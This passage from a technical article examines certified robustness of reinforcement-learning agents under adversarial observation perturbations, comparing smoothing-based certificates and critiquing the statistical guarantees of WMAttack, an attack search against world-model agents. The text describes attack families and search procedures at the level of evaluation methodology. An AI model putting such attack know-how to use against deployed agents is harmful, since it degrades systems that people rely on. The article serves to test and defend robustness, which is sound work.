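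Raising σ makes the same attack budget smaller relative to the noise, but it also makes the task harder for the policy. Kumar and colleagues add noise during training too, so that the policy learns to cope with it.

### From success rates to returns

When the return isn't just 0 or 1, the evaluator can apply the formula separately at each threshold x. The episodes give a lower bound on the probability that the return is at least x, and the formula converts this into a bound under attack. Adding up these bounds over all x gives a certified average return. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the sampling error at all thresholds at once. With 10,000 episodes, there is 95% confidence that every measured probability is within 0.0136 of its true value.

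If returns are roughly normal and the evaluator has run many episodes, the certified average is the measured average minus r/σ standard deviations of the return, so the reduction is smaller for policies whose returns vary less. At r = σ, a policy with an average return of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 has a certified average of about 80.

Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence for each certificate. They tested the Atari games Pong and Freeway and two simple control tasks, Cartpole and Mountain Car. In Cartpole, the policy has to keep a pole upright and earns 1 for each of up to 200 steps. For this task they bounded the chance of surviving to each step separately with Clopper-Pearson intervals, splitting the 5% error probability evenly across the 200 steps. For a step that the policy reached in all 10,000 episodes, this gives a certified chance of 87% at r = 2σ,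 compared with 58% from the inequality for all thresholds, but the improvement over the whole task was slight.

For Cartpole and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the certified return of the smoothed policy was higher than the measured return of an ordinary policy under attack. This was not true for a full game of Pong, which ends when one side has 21 goals. Kumar and colleagues explain that the formula allows for a perturbation that ruins all later rewards, whereas the rounds in Pong are nearly independent. At no more than 0.46 seconds per episode, 10,000 one-goal games take under 80 minutes to evaluate.

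### CROP and ReCePS

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CROP*, used the same kind of noise but limited the attacker's change at each step. If each observation can change by at most e, the total change over H steps is at most e√H. Their simplest certificate subtracts

(range of returns) × √(2/π) × e√H/σ

from the average return under noise. With a range of 1 and a total change of σ, this is a loss of 0.80, so a true success rate of 90% under noise certifies only 10%. The threshold formula gives 61% in the same case. Wu and colleagues themselves describe the subtraction as usually loose and offer a certificate for percentiles instead. With the same total change, the median return under attack is at least the 16th percentile of the return under noise. That is more informative, but an attack could cause a disaster in a third of episodes without moving the median much.

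CROP can also certify single decisions. Many policies estimate the value of each available action and take the highest. Wu and colleagues average these estimates over many noisy copies of one observation and scale them to between 0 and 1. If the best action then has value a and the runner-up b, no change smaller than

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(a) − Φ⁻¹(b))

can alter the decision. For values of 0.7 and 0.4, this is 0.39σ. If all the decisions in an episode withstand the attack, the return stays the same. If some don't, the evaluator has to follow each alternative action and everything that could come after it. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are over a million courses to check.

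Wu and colleagues applied CROP to nine training methods in four environments. They compared the certified returns with the returns under actual attacks and judged that the certificates were often tight. On Freeway, the defence by Oikarinen and colleagues had the strongest certificates.

In *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Marcolino and colleagues proposed ReCePS, a method that needs no thresholds. It starts from the distribution of episodes under noise alone. An attacker with a limited budget can move this distribution only a limited distance, so the evaluator looks for the lowest average return among all distributions within that distance. The dual of this problem has only two unknowns, and any permitted values for them give a valid lower bound. Mu and colleagues used 1,000 episodes to find good values, then 10,000 new ones to compute the bound at 99%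 confidence with Hoeffding's inequality. The two sets of episodes must be separate for the same reason that a winning attack must be re-tested on new episodes.

Mu and colleagues report higher certified returns than the threshold method, especially on Freeway with larger budgets, but little improvement is possible. For any distribution of returns, one can build a one-decision game like the one above in which the attacker lowers the average return to exactly the threshold bound. A valid certificate based only on returns under noise therefore can't exceed that bound, and any gain must come from finer thresholds or a better treatment of sampling error. The largest budgets in their Freeway comparison are 8σ and 13σ, but at 99% confidence, 10,000 episodes without a failure can't certify a 50% success rate for budgets above 3.3σ.

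ReCePS also covers an attacker who replaces the policy's actions, which noise on the observations can't protect against. To defend against this attacker, the smoothed policy sometimes takes a different action at random. In Cartpole, Mu and colleagues set the probability of a random change to 0.16 and 0.3 and computed certificates for up to ten replaced actions per episode.

ReCePS gives another version for attackers whose absolute changes add up to at most r. The threshold formula already covers these attackers, because the square root of the summed squares of the changes is never larger than the sum of their absolute values. It also certifies higher success rates. With p = 0.883 and r = σ, it certifies 57.5%, compared with 50.0% for a bound based on the distance ReCePS uses for these attackers.

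### Certificates for risk-averse users

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extended ReCePS to a measure that penalises them, the exponential utility

(1/β) ln(average of exp(β × return)), with β below 0.

A policy that always earns a return of 0.9 scores 0.9 for any β. A policy that earns a return of 1 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest has the same average return, but it scores 0.75 at β = −2.

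Li and colleagues also prove that the distance used in ReCePS is at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1 when the absolute changes add up to at most r. The formula printed by Mu and colleagues is probably a misprint, because it gives 0.32 for a budget of zero, where the distance must be zero.

In their derivation, Li and colleagues assume that the attacker alters only the first observation. The threshold method of Kumar and colleagues can bound the exponential utility for attackers who act at any step, because this utility never falls when the chance of exceeding each threshold rises. Li and colleagues use 99% confidence but don't give the number of episodes.

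Their experiments tested whether training a policy to avoid risk also improves its certificate. It generally did, up to a point. In a simulated moon landing, certified returns rose as the β used in training went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A simpler task, in which the policy decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out, suggests why. A repair costs 2, or 5 once the machine has reached its worst condition. A risk-averse policy repairs earlier, so a misleading reading of the machine's condition is less likely to make it wait too long. An extremely risk-averse policy wastes money on needless repairs.

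The improvement was largest for large budgets, where the certificates are least informative. In the landing task, σ was 0.05 and the budgets ranged up to 1, or 20σ. At a budget of 4σ, the distance above is already 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, so a bound based on it is close to the lowest return the policy can get. Differences between policies at such budgets mostly reflect their worst episodes.

### Bounds computed from the network

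An evaluator with access to the policy's weights can compute some guarantees without sampling. The calculation replaces each input with an interval and finds the range of every later quantity. For example, if two inputs are 0.5 and 0.3 and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ outputs a value between 0.4 and 1.0. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for the value of each action. If the lowest value for one action is above the highest value for every other action, no permitted change can alter the decision.

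These ranges are often wider than necessary because the calculation ignores how quantities depend on one another. If two units both output x₁, their difference is always zero, but the interval calculation allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. CARRL, a method that Li and colleagues review, computes such ranges and takes the action with the highest guaranteed value. Kumar and colleagues object that this guarantee concerns the network's value estimates, which may differ from the policy's actual return.

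To bound the return of a whole episode, the evaluator also has to track every state that the robot could reach after each action. *Abstract interpretation* is the general technique of computing with sets instead of single values. Applying it here requires equations for the environment, or a learned model with a proven limit on its error. Otherwise the guarantee applies to the model and not to the real robot. Overestimates of the set also compound. If each step makes the set 20% wider than necessary, it is about 9,100 times too wide after 50 steps.

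| Method | Access needed | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing and ReCePS | Episodes with noise added | The noise stays on in use, and the attacker's total change is small compared with it |
| CROP for single decisions | The estimated value of each action | The range of those values is known |
| Interval bounds on decisions | The network's weights | The change to each observation is limited |
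| Abstract interpretation of whole episodes | The weights and a model of the environment | The model's error is limited |

Interval methods need no episodes and have no failure probability when the equations are exact. They are hard to apply to the surgical robot because the evaluator would need equations for how the foam cube moves and how the camera image changes with it. Policy smoothing only requires running the robot with noise added to its observations.

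### Bounding the worst case from both sides

A certificate and an attack search give complementary evidence:

certified performance ≤ worst-case performance ≤ performance under the best-found attack.

The worst case lies somewhere between the two ends, so the best attack found can fall short of the strongest attack in the threat model by at most the distance between them. An evaluator can therefore make a claim about the whole threat model, which attack search alone doesn't support.

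Suppose that the smoothed policy again succeeds in 900 of 1,000 episodes without an attack, and the attacker's budget is σ/2. The evaluator assigns half of the failure probability, 0.025, to each confidence bound. The lower bound on the success rate without an attack is then 88.0%, and the certified rate is 75%. A separate search finds an attack within the same budget. In 1,000 new episodes under that attack, the policy succeeds 840 times, and the upper bound on its success rate is 86%. With probability at least 0.95, the policy's worst-case success rate is therefore between 75% and 86%, and no permitted attack reduces the success rate by more than about 11 percentage points beyond the attack found.

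If both measured rates stayed the same, 2,000 episodes for each end would reduce the difference between the ends to just under 0.10, within the running case's tolerance. These 4,000 episodes, plus those used for the search, would cover infinitely many attacks, while equal allocation needs 165,900 episodes for a list of 100. The saving in episodes depends on the small budget and on an attack that comes close to the certificate. Even with unlimited episodes, the ends would be 78% and 84%, and only a stronger attack or a certificate that uses more information about the policy could close that gap.

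In practice the gap can be much wider. Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed policies, running 1,000 episodes for each result, or 250 for Mountain Car, and the policies did far better than their certificates guaranteed. The researchers couldn't tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks weak. Smoothed policies are difficult to attack because they act on a single noisy observation at each step. The attack averaged over 128 noise samples per step, so it could make an action the best one on average, but the policy could still choose a different action based on the one sample it received.

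They also tried three to six attack settings for each task and reported the strongest at each budget, using the same episodes to choose the setting and to measure the result. An evaluator who wants a valid upper end has to re-test the chosen attack on new episodes.

Both ends of the interval must refer to the same policy. Adding noise changes how a policy acts, so the smoothed and unsmoothed versions are different policies even if they share every weight. In the Pong and Cartpole results, the smoothed policy's certified return is higher than the unsmoothed policy's return under attack, so combining the two figures would put the lower end above the upper end. The mismatch is harder to notice when the figures fall in the expected order. If the smoothed policy has a certified success rate of 75% and an attack reduces the unsmoothed policy's rate to 84%, then 75% to 84% looks like a reasonable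 interval, but it need not contain the worst-case rate of either policy.

The noise level, the attacker's budget, the starting conditions and the definition of success must also match. If the operator turns the noise off after the evaluation to improve everyday performance, the certificate no longer applies, and an attack found with the noise on must be retested.

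## Checking a published guarantee: WMAttack

Guo and colleagues published their attack search, *WMAttack*, in May 2026. An appendix gives a formula for how far the reported attack may fall below the best one in the search space, given the number of episodes. Guo and colleagues don't claim that their experiments meet this guarantee, and they state that the method is not meant to certify robustness or guarantee a global optimum. Putting numbers into the formula shows how far a typical attack search is from proving that its best attack is near-optimal.

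### How the search works

WMAttack targets *world-model agents*. These agents learn to predict how their environment will respond, compress what they see into an internal state, and use that state to choose actions. The main experiments test DreamerV3 on 26 Atari games and 20 simulated control tasks, and smaller ones test DreamerV2, TD-MPC2 and IRIS. The attacker can change each pixel of the images the agent sees by a limited amount, but can't alter the agent's weights, the environment or the rewards.

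There are five attack families. APGD-CE and APGD-DLR adjust the pixels step by step, each to increase a different measure of error. FAB searches for a small change that makes the agent choose a different action. Square Attack tries square patches and needs no access to the network. PhysCond-WMA exploits weaknesses specific to world models. The main Atari runs use all of these except Square Attack, which was too slow.

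The search starts from attacks that worked on similar tasks. It tests each candidate on a few "scout" episodes, re-runs the most promising on more, and uses the results to propose new attacks. To judge which tasks are similar, the evaluator runs the agent without an attack and compares a summary of its internal states, predictions, actions and rewards with summaries from earlier tasks.

### The utility score

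The search ranks attacks by a score that combines four quantities:

utility = drop + 0.25 × flip rate − 0.15 × ln(1 + time) − 0.05 × variability.

The drop is the normalised drop in return defined earlier, which divides by the size of the undisturbed return plus one. The flip rate is the share of decisions in which the attack changes the agent's action. Time is how long the evaluator takes to test the configuration. Variability is the standard deviation of the attacked returns, normalised in the same way as the drop.

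The attack with the highest utility isn't always the strongest. On 13 of the 26 Atari games, an attack from another family caused a larger measured drop than the one reported as best. On Up'n Down, for example, a PhysCond-WMA attack caused a drop of 0.890, compared with 0.709 for the reported APGD-CE attack, but scored lower on utility. On three games, the difference in drop exceeds the running case's tolerance of 0.1. A proof that an attack is near-optimal in utility therefore wouldn't show that it is near-optimal in strength.

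The time term also penalises careful measurement. Testing an attack on ten times as many episodes takes about ten times as long, which lowers the attack's utility by about 0.35 even if the attack is unchanged.

### Main results

The two baselines on Atari are random search and the simpler language-model search mentioned earlier, which Guo and colleagues adapted from a system called Claudini. The language-model search is the stronger of the two.

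| Tasks | Method | Mean drop | Flip rate | Utility | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Random | 0.446 | 0.377 | −0.163 | 73 |
| Atari | Claudini-style | 0.497 | 0.400 | −0.132 | 77 |
| Atari | WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.660 | 0.430 | 106 |
| Control | Random | 0.352 | 0.721 | −0.123 | 59 |
| Control | Claudini-style | 0.319 | 0.705 | −0.137 | 55 |
| Control | WMAttack | 0.682 | 0.800 | 0.174 | 120 |

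Private Eye contributes much of the Atari average, with a drop of 7.146 under WMAttack. Without that game, WMAttack's mean falls from 1.034 to 0.789 and the Claudini-style mean from 0.497 to 0.418. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), which discusses this problem for the same 26 games, explains that a good result on one game can raise the mean a great deal without revealing much about the others. WMAttack's advantage doesn't depend on Private Eye, since its median is also higher, at 0.81 compared with 0.37 for the Claudini-style search.

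Freeway distorts the average in the other direction. Every method produced a drop of exactly zero, although WMAttack's best attack changed the agent's action in 52% of decisions. The agent's return was probably already at its minimum before the attack and couldn't fall further, so the zero drop isn't evidence of robustness. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) retrained DreamerV3 and reported a score of 0.0 on Freeway without any attack, the same as the published score.

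### The bound and its terms

The appendix assumes a finite list of K configurations, m episodes for each, and returns that lie between known limits. Let B be the width of that interval divided by the size of the undisturbed return plus one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every configuration's measured utility is then within

ζ = (B + 0.25) √(ln(4K/δ)/(2m))

of its true utility. Suppose that the reported attack's measured utility is at most η below the highest in the whole search space. Its true utility is then at most η + 2ζ below the highest true utility.

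B accounts for sampling error in the average return, and 0.25 accounts for sampling error in the flip rate, which lies between 0 and 1 and has a weight of 0.25 in the utility. Each of the K configurations has two averages, and each average can be too high or too low, so the union bound has 4K terms. ζ is doubled for the same reason that equal allocation keeps every error below ε/2. If the reported attack has the highest measured utility of all K configurations, η is zero.

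### Putting numbers in

The calculation needs four assumptions.

- Every whole-number setting counts as an option, as in the earlier count, which gives 3,648 configurations for the four Atari families.
- The normalised range B is 1.
- The failure probability δ is 0.05.
- The reported attack has the highest measured utility in the search space, so η is zero.

An allowance 2ζ of 0.1 means ζ = 0.05, which requires 3,933 episodes per configuration. The equal-allocation formula gives 2,379 for the same K. Most of the difference comes from the flip rate, which widens the range from 1 to 1.25.

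| Episodes per configuration | Allowance (2ζ) | Total episodes for one game |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.98 | 36,480 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 364,800 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 3,648,000 |
| 3,933 | 0.10 | 14,347,584 |

Guo and colleagues don't state how many episodes they ran. Their experimental section refers to an appendix for the rollout budgets, but that appendix gives only the attack settings. Episode counts in other papers suggest what is usual. *MuDreamer* (2024) averages undisturbed Atari scores over 10 episodes for each training seed, and *DyMoDreamer* (2025) uses 100 episodes. For attacks on simpler tasks, *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) uses 40 episodes for each of three seeds at every perturbation size, or 120 for each fully specified attack.

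The published scores also make an episode count near 3,933 very unlikely. On Freeway, the best attack had a drop of 0, a flip rate of 0.524 and a utility of −0.621, so the penalties totalled 0.752. If every return was zero, variability was also zero and the whole penalty came from time. If time was measured in seconds, that penalty corresponds to about 150 seconds. Running 3,933 episodes in that time would mean finishing about 26 a second while computing an attack of up to 18 optimisation steps at each decision.

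With 10 episodes per configuration, the allowance would be 1.98, or 3.5 times WMAttack's reported utility advantage of 0.56 over the Claudini-style search. This doesn't cast doubt on the advantage, because sampling errors partly cancel in an average over 26 games, whereas the allowance has to hold for every configuration on a single game. With an allowance that large, the search space for that game could contain a far more damaging attack than the one reported, even if the evaluator had tried all 3,648 configurations.

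### Most configurations were never tried

The bound compares the reported attack with every configuration in the search space. WMAttack tried an average of 10.66 configurations on Atari. The paper also plots progress over the first eight configurations for each attack family, so the average probably refers to one family on one game. Four families would then total about 43 configurations per game, or 1.2% of the 3,648 in the search space. The remaining configurations have no measured utility, so η is unknown and the bound can't limit the coverage gap.

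It can still limit estimation error among the attacks the evaluator tried. If the evaluator planned 43 configurations in advance and ran new episodes for each, an allowance of 0.1 would require 2,545 episodes per configuration, or about 109,000 in all. The evaluator could then conclude that the reported attack is within 0.1 of the best of those 43.

Even this requires the same minimum number of episodes for each configuration, but the scout-and-confirm procedure gives most candidates only the scout episodes. A candidate dropped after three episodes has a margin of 1.81, however many episodes the eventual winner gets. A valid elimination rule has to set its thresholds from such margins, as the plans for dropping weak attacks do.

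Guo and colleagues argue separately that their search should find good attacks. Let p be the probability that a proposed attack is good, meaning that its utility is within η of the best. A batch of b independent proposals then includes at least one good attack with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ. If p is 0.05, a batch of four succeeds 19% of the time, and the search needs about 5.4 batches on average. Feedback helps by raising p. If it moves the proposals halfway towards an ideal distribution that puts half its weight on good attacks, p rises to 0.275 and the next batch succeeds 72% of the time.

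The mathematics is sound, but nobody knows p or the ideal distribution for a real search. The ideal distribution weights each attack according to its true utility, which the evaluator is trying to find out. Guo and colleagues therefore present the improvement as conditional, since feedback may not help if it is too noisy or points towards the wrong attacks.

WMAttack's measure of search efficiency has a similar limit. On 87.5% of the pairs of Atari game and attack family, WMAttack reached 90% of its final best utility within the search budget. This measure compares the search only with its own best result, so a search that quickly found a mediocre attack and never improved on it would also score well.

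### Perturbations above the declared limit

The six best Atari attacks that exceed the declared perturbation limit of 20 brightness levels per pixel weaken the guarantee in a different way. They can't support a claim about an attacker who must stay within that limit. Raising the limit to 26 would increase K from 3,648 to 4,800 and the number of episodes per configuration only from 3,933 to 4,019, but the guarantee would then apply to a different threat model.

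On another eight games, the best attack is exactly at the limit of 20. Because 14 of the 26 best attacks are at or above the limit, even larger perturbations might well do more damage. An evaluator should therefore fix the perturbation limit as part of the threat model and report results separately for each limit, instead of selecting it through the search.

However, the larger perturbations don't explain WMAttack's advantage. On the 20 games where its best attack stays within the limit, its mean drop is 1.093, compared with 0.539 for the Claudini-style search. The difference of 0.554 is slightly larger than the 0.537 over all 26 games.

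### Wide returns and an uncertain baseline

A normalised range of 1 is optimistic for many games. Pong returns run from −21 to 21, so the normalised range is 2 for an agent that averages 20 when undisturbed. An allowance of 0.1 then requires 12,741 episodes per configuration.

The gap between the best and worst attack families on Private Eye implies a range of at least 10.4, as calculated earlier. With that range and 3,648 configurations, the bound requires about 287,000 episodes per configuration, or over a billion in total. With 10 episodes per configuration, the allowance would be about 17.

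Scores on Private Eye also varied greatly from episode to episode. Its best attack had total penalties of 1.34, compared with at most 1.04 for the best attack on any other game. If testing on Private Eye took no longer than on the slowest of the other games, variability must account for at least 0.30 of the penalty. Dividing by the weight of 0.05 gives a standard deviation of at least 5.9. With 10 episodes, the drop of 7.146 would have a standard error of at least about 1.9.

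The bound also treats the undisturbed return as known, although the evaluator has to estimate it. The drop is measured from this return and then divided by it, so an error can change the result a great deal. Published returns for DreamerV3 on Private Eye vary widely. The usual figure is 3,238, *MuDreamer* lists 882, and the retrained agent in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* scored 100. If an attack lowers the average return to −622, the drop is 1.19 for an undisturbed return of 3,238, 1.70 for 882, and 7.15 for 100.

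These figures come from separately trained agents, so the differences aren't necessarily measurement error. But a reader who doesn't know the undisturbed return can't tell whether a drop of 7.146 reflects an unusually harmful attack or a small divisor. Using the wrong undisturbed return would shift and rescale all the drops on a given game together, so the same attack would still have the largest drop. The attack with the highest utility could change, though, because the other terms in the utility wouldn't rescale.

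The appendix treats variability more loosely, assuming that the error in estimating it fits within the same bound. Leaving out a separate term for this error matters little here, because with a range of 1 and 3,933 episodes, Maurer and Pontil's bound on the standard deviation adds only about 0.008 to the allowance of 0.1.

### Why the scores fell during the search

Guo and colleagues removed the retrieval of earlier attacks, the feedback, or both to see what each contributes. Each cell below gives the score in the first round and at the end of the search.

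| Variant | Drop | Flip rate | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and feedback | 0.770 → 0.665 | 0.573 → 0.568 | 0.397 → 0.020 |
| Feedback only | 0.445 → 0.349 | 0.394 → 0.396 | 0.048 → −0.325 |
| Retrieval only | 0.744 → 0.645 | 0.580 → 0.572 | 0.245 → −0.046 |
| Neither | 0.687 → 0.615 | 0.604 → 0.602 | 0.214 → −0.048 |

These are averages over all 104 pairs of game and attack family. The headline drop of 1.034 is higher partly because it uses only one family for each game.

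Utility fell between the first round and the end of the search in all four variants. A search that keeps its best attack can't end with lower utility than it started with if it measures both the same way, so the measurement must have changed, and the paper doesn't explain how.

The optimizer's curse is a likely cause. If the first figure comes from the scout episodes that made a candidate look promising, and the final figure from a longer re-test, the measured drop should shrink. The flip rate should fall much less, because it averages over every decision in an episode and so varies less by chance. The table shows this pattern even for the variants without feedback, so the feedback can't be the main cause.

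The utilities also suggest that the re-test was longer. The full method's utility fell by 0.377, but the changes in drop and flip rate account for only 0.106. If the remaining 0.271 comes from the time penalty, the re-test took about six times as long as the first measurement. More optimisation steps per attack could also explain the extra time, but they would probably have changed more of the agent's actions, and the flip rate didn't rise.

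Two other explanations are hard to exclude. If the evaluator remeasured the undisturbed return for the final result, all the drops on a game would change while the flip rates stayed the same. A single erratic game could also move the averages. For PhysCond-WMA, the mean drop in the full method went from 1.017 to 0.819, and a decrease of about 5.1 in the drop on Private Eye alone would produce that change. For APGD-CE, the mean went only from 0.813 to 0.795. Selection bias probably explains part of the decline, but outsiders can't determine how much without episode counts and first-round results for each game.

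Feedback can't affect the first round, so the two variants without retrieval should start with similar scores, but their first-round drops in the table are 0.445 and 0.687. Either the two runs differed in some other way, or chance alone can move these averages by about 0.24. If chance explains the gap, the falls of 0.07 to 0.11 within each variant could also be noise, although it would be surprising for all four to go in the same direction.

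### What the results do support

WMAttack caused a larger performance drop than either baseline on 24 of the 26 Atari games, with one loss and one tie. If it had only an even chance of beating the better baseline on each game, the probability of it winning at least 24 of the 25 untied games would be less than one in a million.

WMAttack took 38% longer than the Claudini-style search on Atari and about twice as long as either baseline on the control tasks. The extra time doesn't seem to explain its whole advantage, because its first proposals were already strong. With APGD-DLR on Atari, WMAttack's average utility was 0.269 after one configuration, while random search reached only 0.029 after eight. With FAB, however, WMAttack did worse than random search after eight configurations (−0.070 versus 0.069).

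The results are also good evidence that these agents aren't robust, although the exact strength of each attack would need a re-test.

On a few tasks, an attack can come so close to the maximum possible drop that no other attack could be much stronger. Returns on the control tasks can't fall below zero, so the drop can't exceed 1. WMAttack's measured drop was at least 0.95 on five of the 20 tasks: acrobot swing-up, hopper hop, hopper stand and the sparse-reward versions of cart-pole balance and swing-up. If a re-test confirmed a true drop above 0.9, no attack in the threat model could be more than 0.1 stronger, regardless of how many configurations were tried. Pong may be similar. The drop of 1.971 would be the largest possible for an agent with an undisturbed average of 19.6, since it would mean losing every game 21–0.

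This argument doesn't apply to most of the other tasks. The best attack on Seaquest caused a drop of 0.275, and the best attack on the walker-stand task caused a drop of 0.149. Those agents may be fairly robust, or the search may have missed attacks that would defeat them.

### Figures that would let a reader check

Andam and colleagues note that earlier work often leaves out the attack search space, and Mohan and colleagues point out that robustness claims are hard to compare because attack settings, perturbation limits and reporting differ. To verify a claim of near-optimality, a reader needs the following figures for each task.

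| Figure to report | Why it matters | In the WMAttack paper |
|---|---|---|
| Set of attacks covered by the claim, with ε and δ | Defines what "near-optimal" means | No such claim |
| Every setting and its allowed values | Gives K | Ranges for three settings, exceeded on six Atari games |
| Log of all configurations tried, in order | Shows the coverage and how much selection took place | Average number only |
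| Episodes per configuration, scout and confirmation separately | Gives the estimation error | Not stated |
| Undisturbed return, with its episode count and spread | Fixes the scale of the drop | Not stated |
| Lowest and highest possible return | Gives the range B | Not stated |
| Winner's drop on new episodes, with an interval | Removes selection bias | No interval, and no separate re-test identified |

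The log should also include the seeds. In *RoAd-RL*, each episode's seed is (10,007 × experiment seed + episode number) mod 2³¹, so a reader can reconstruct every start from the experiment seeds and the number of episodes. An evaluator can draw new starts for the confirmation run by choosing an experiment seed that the search didn't use.
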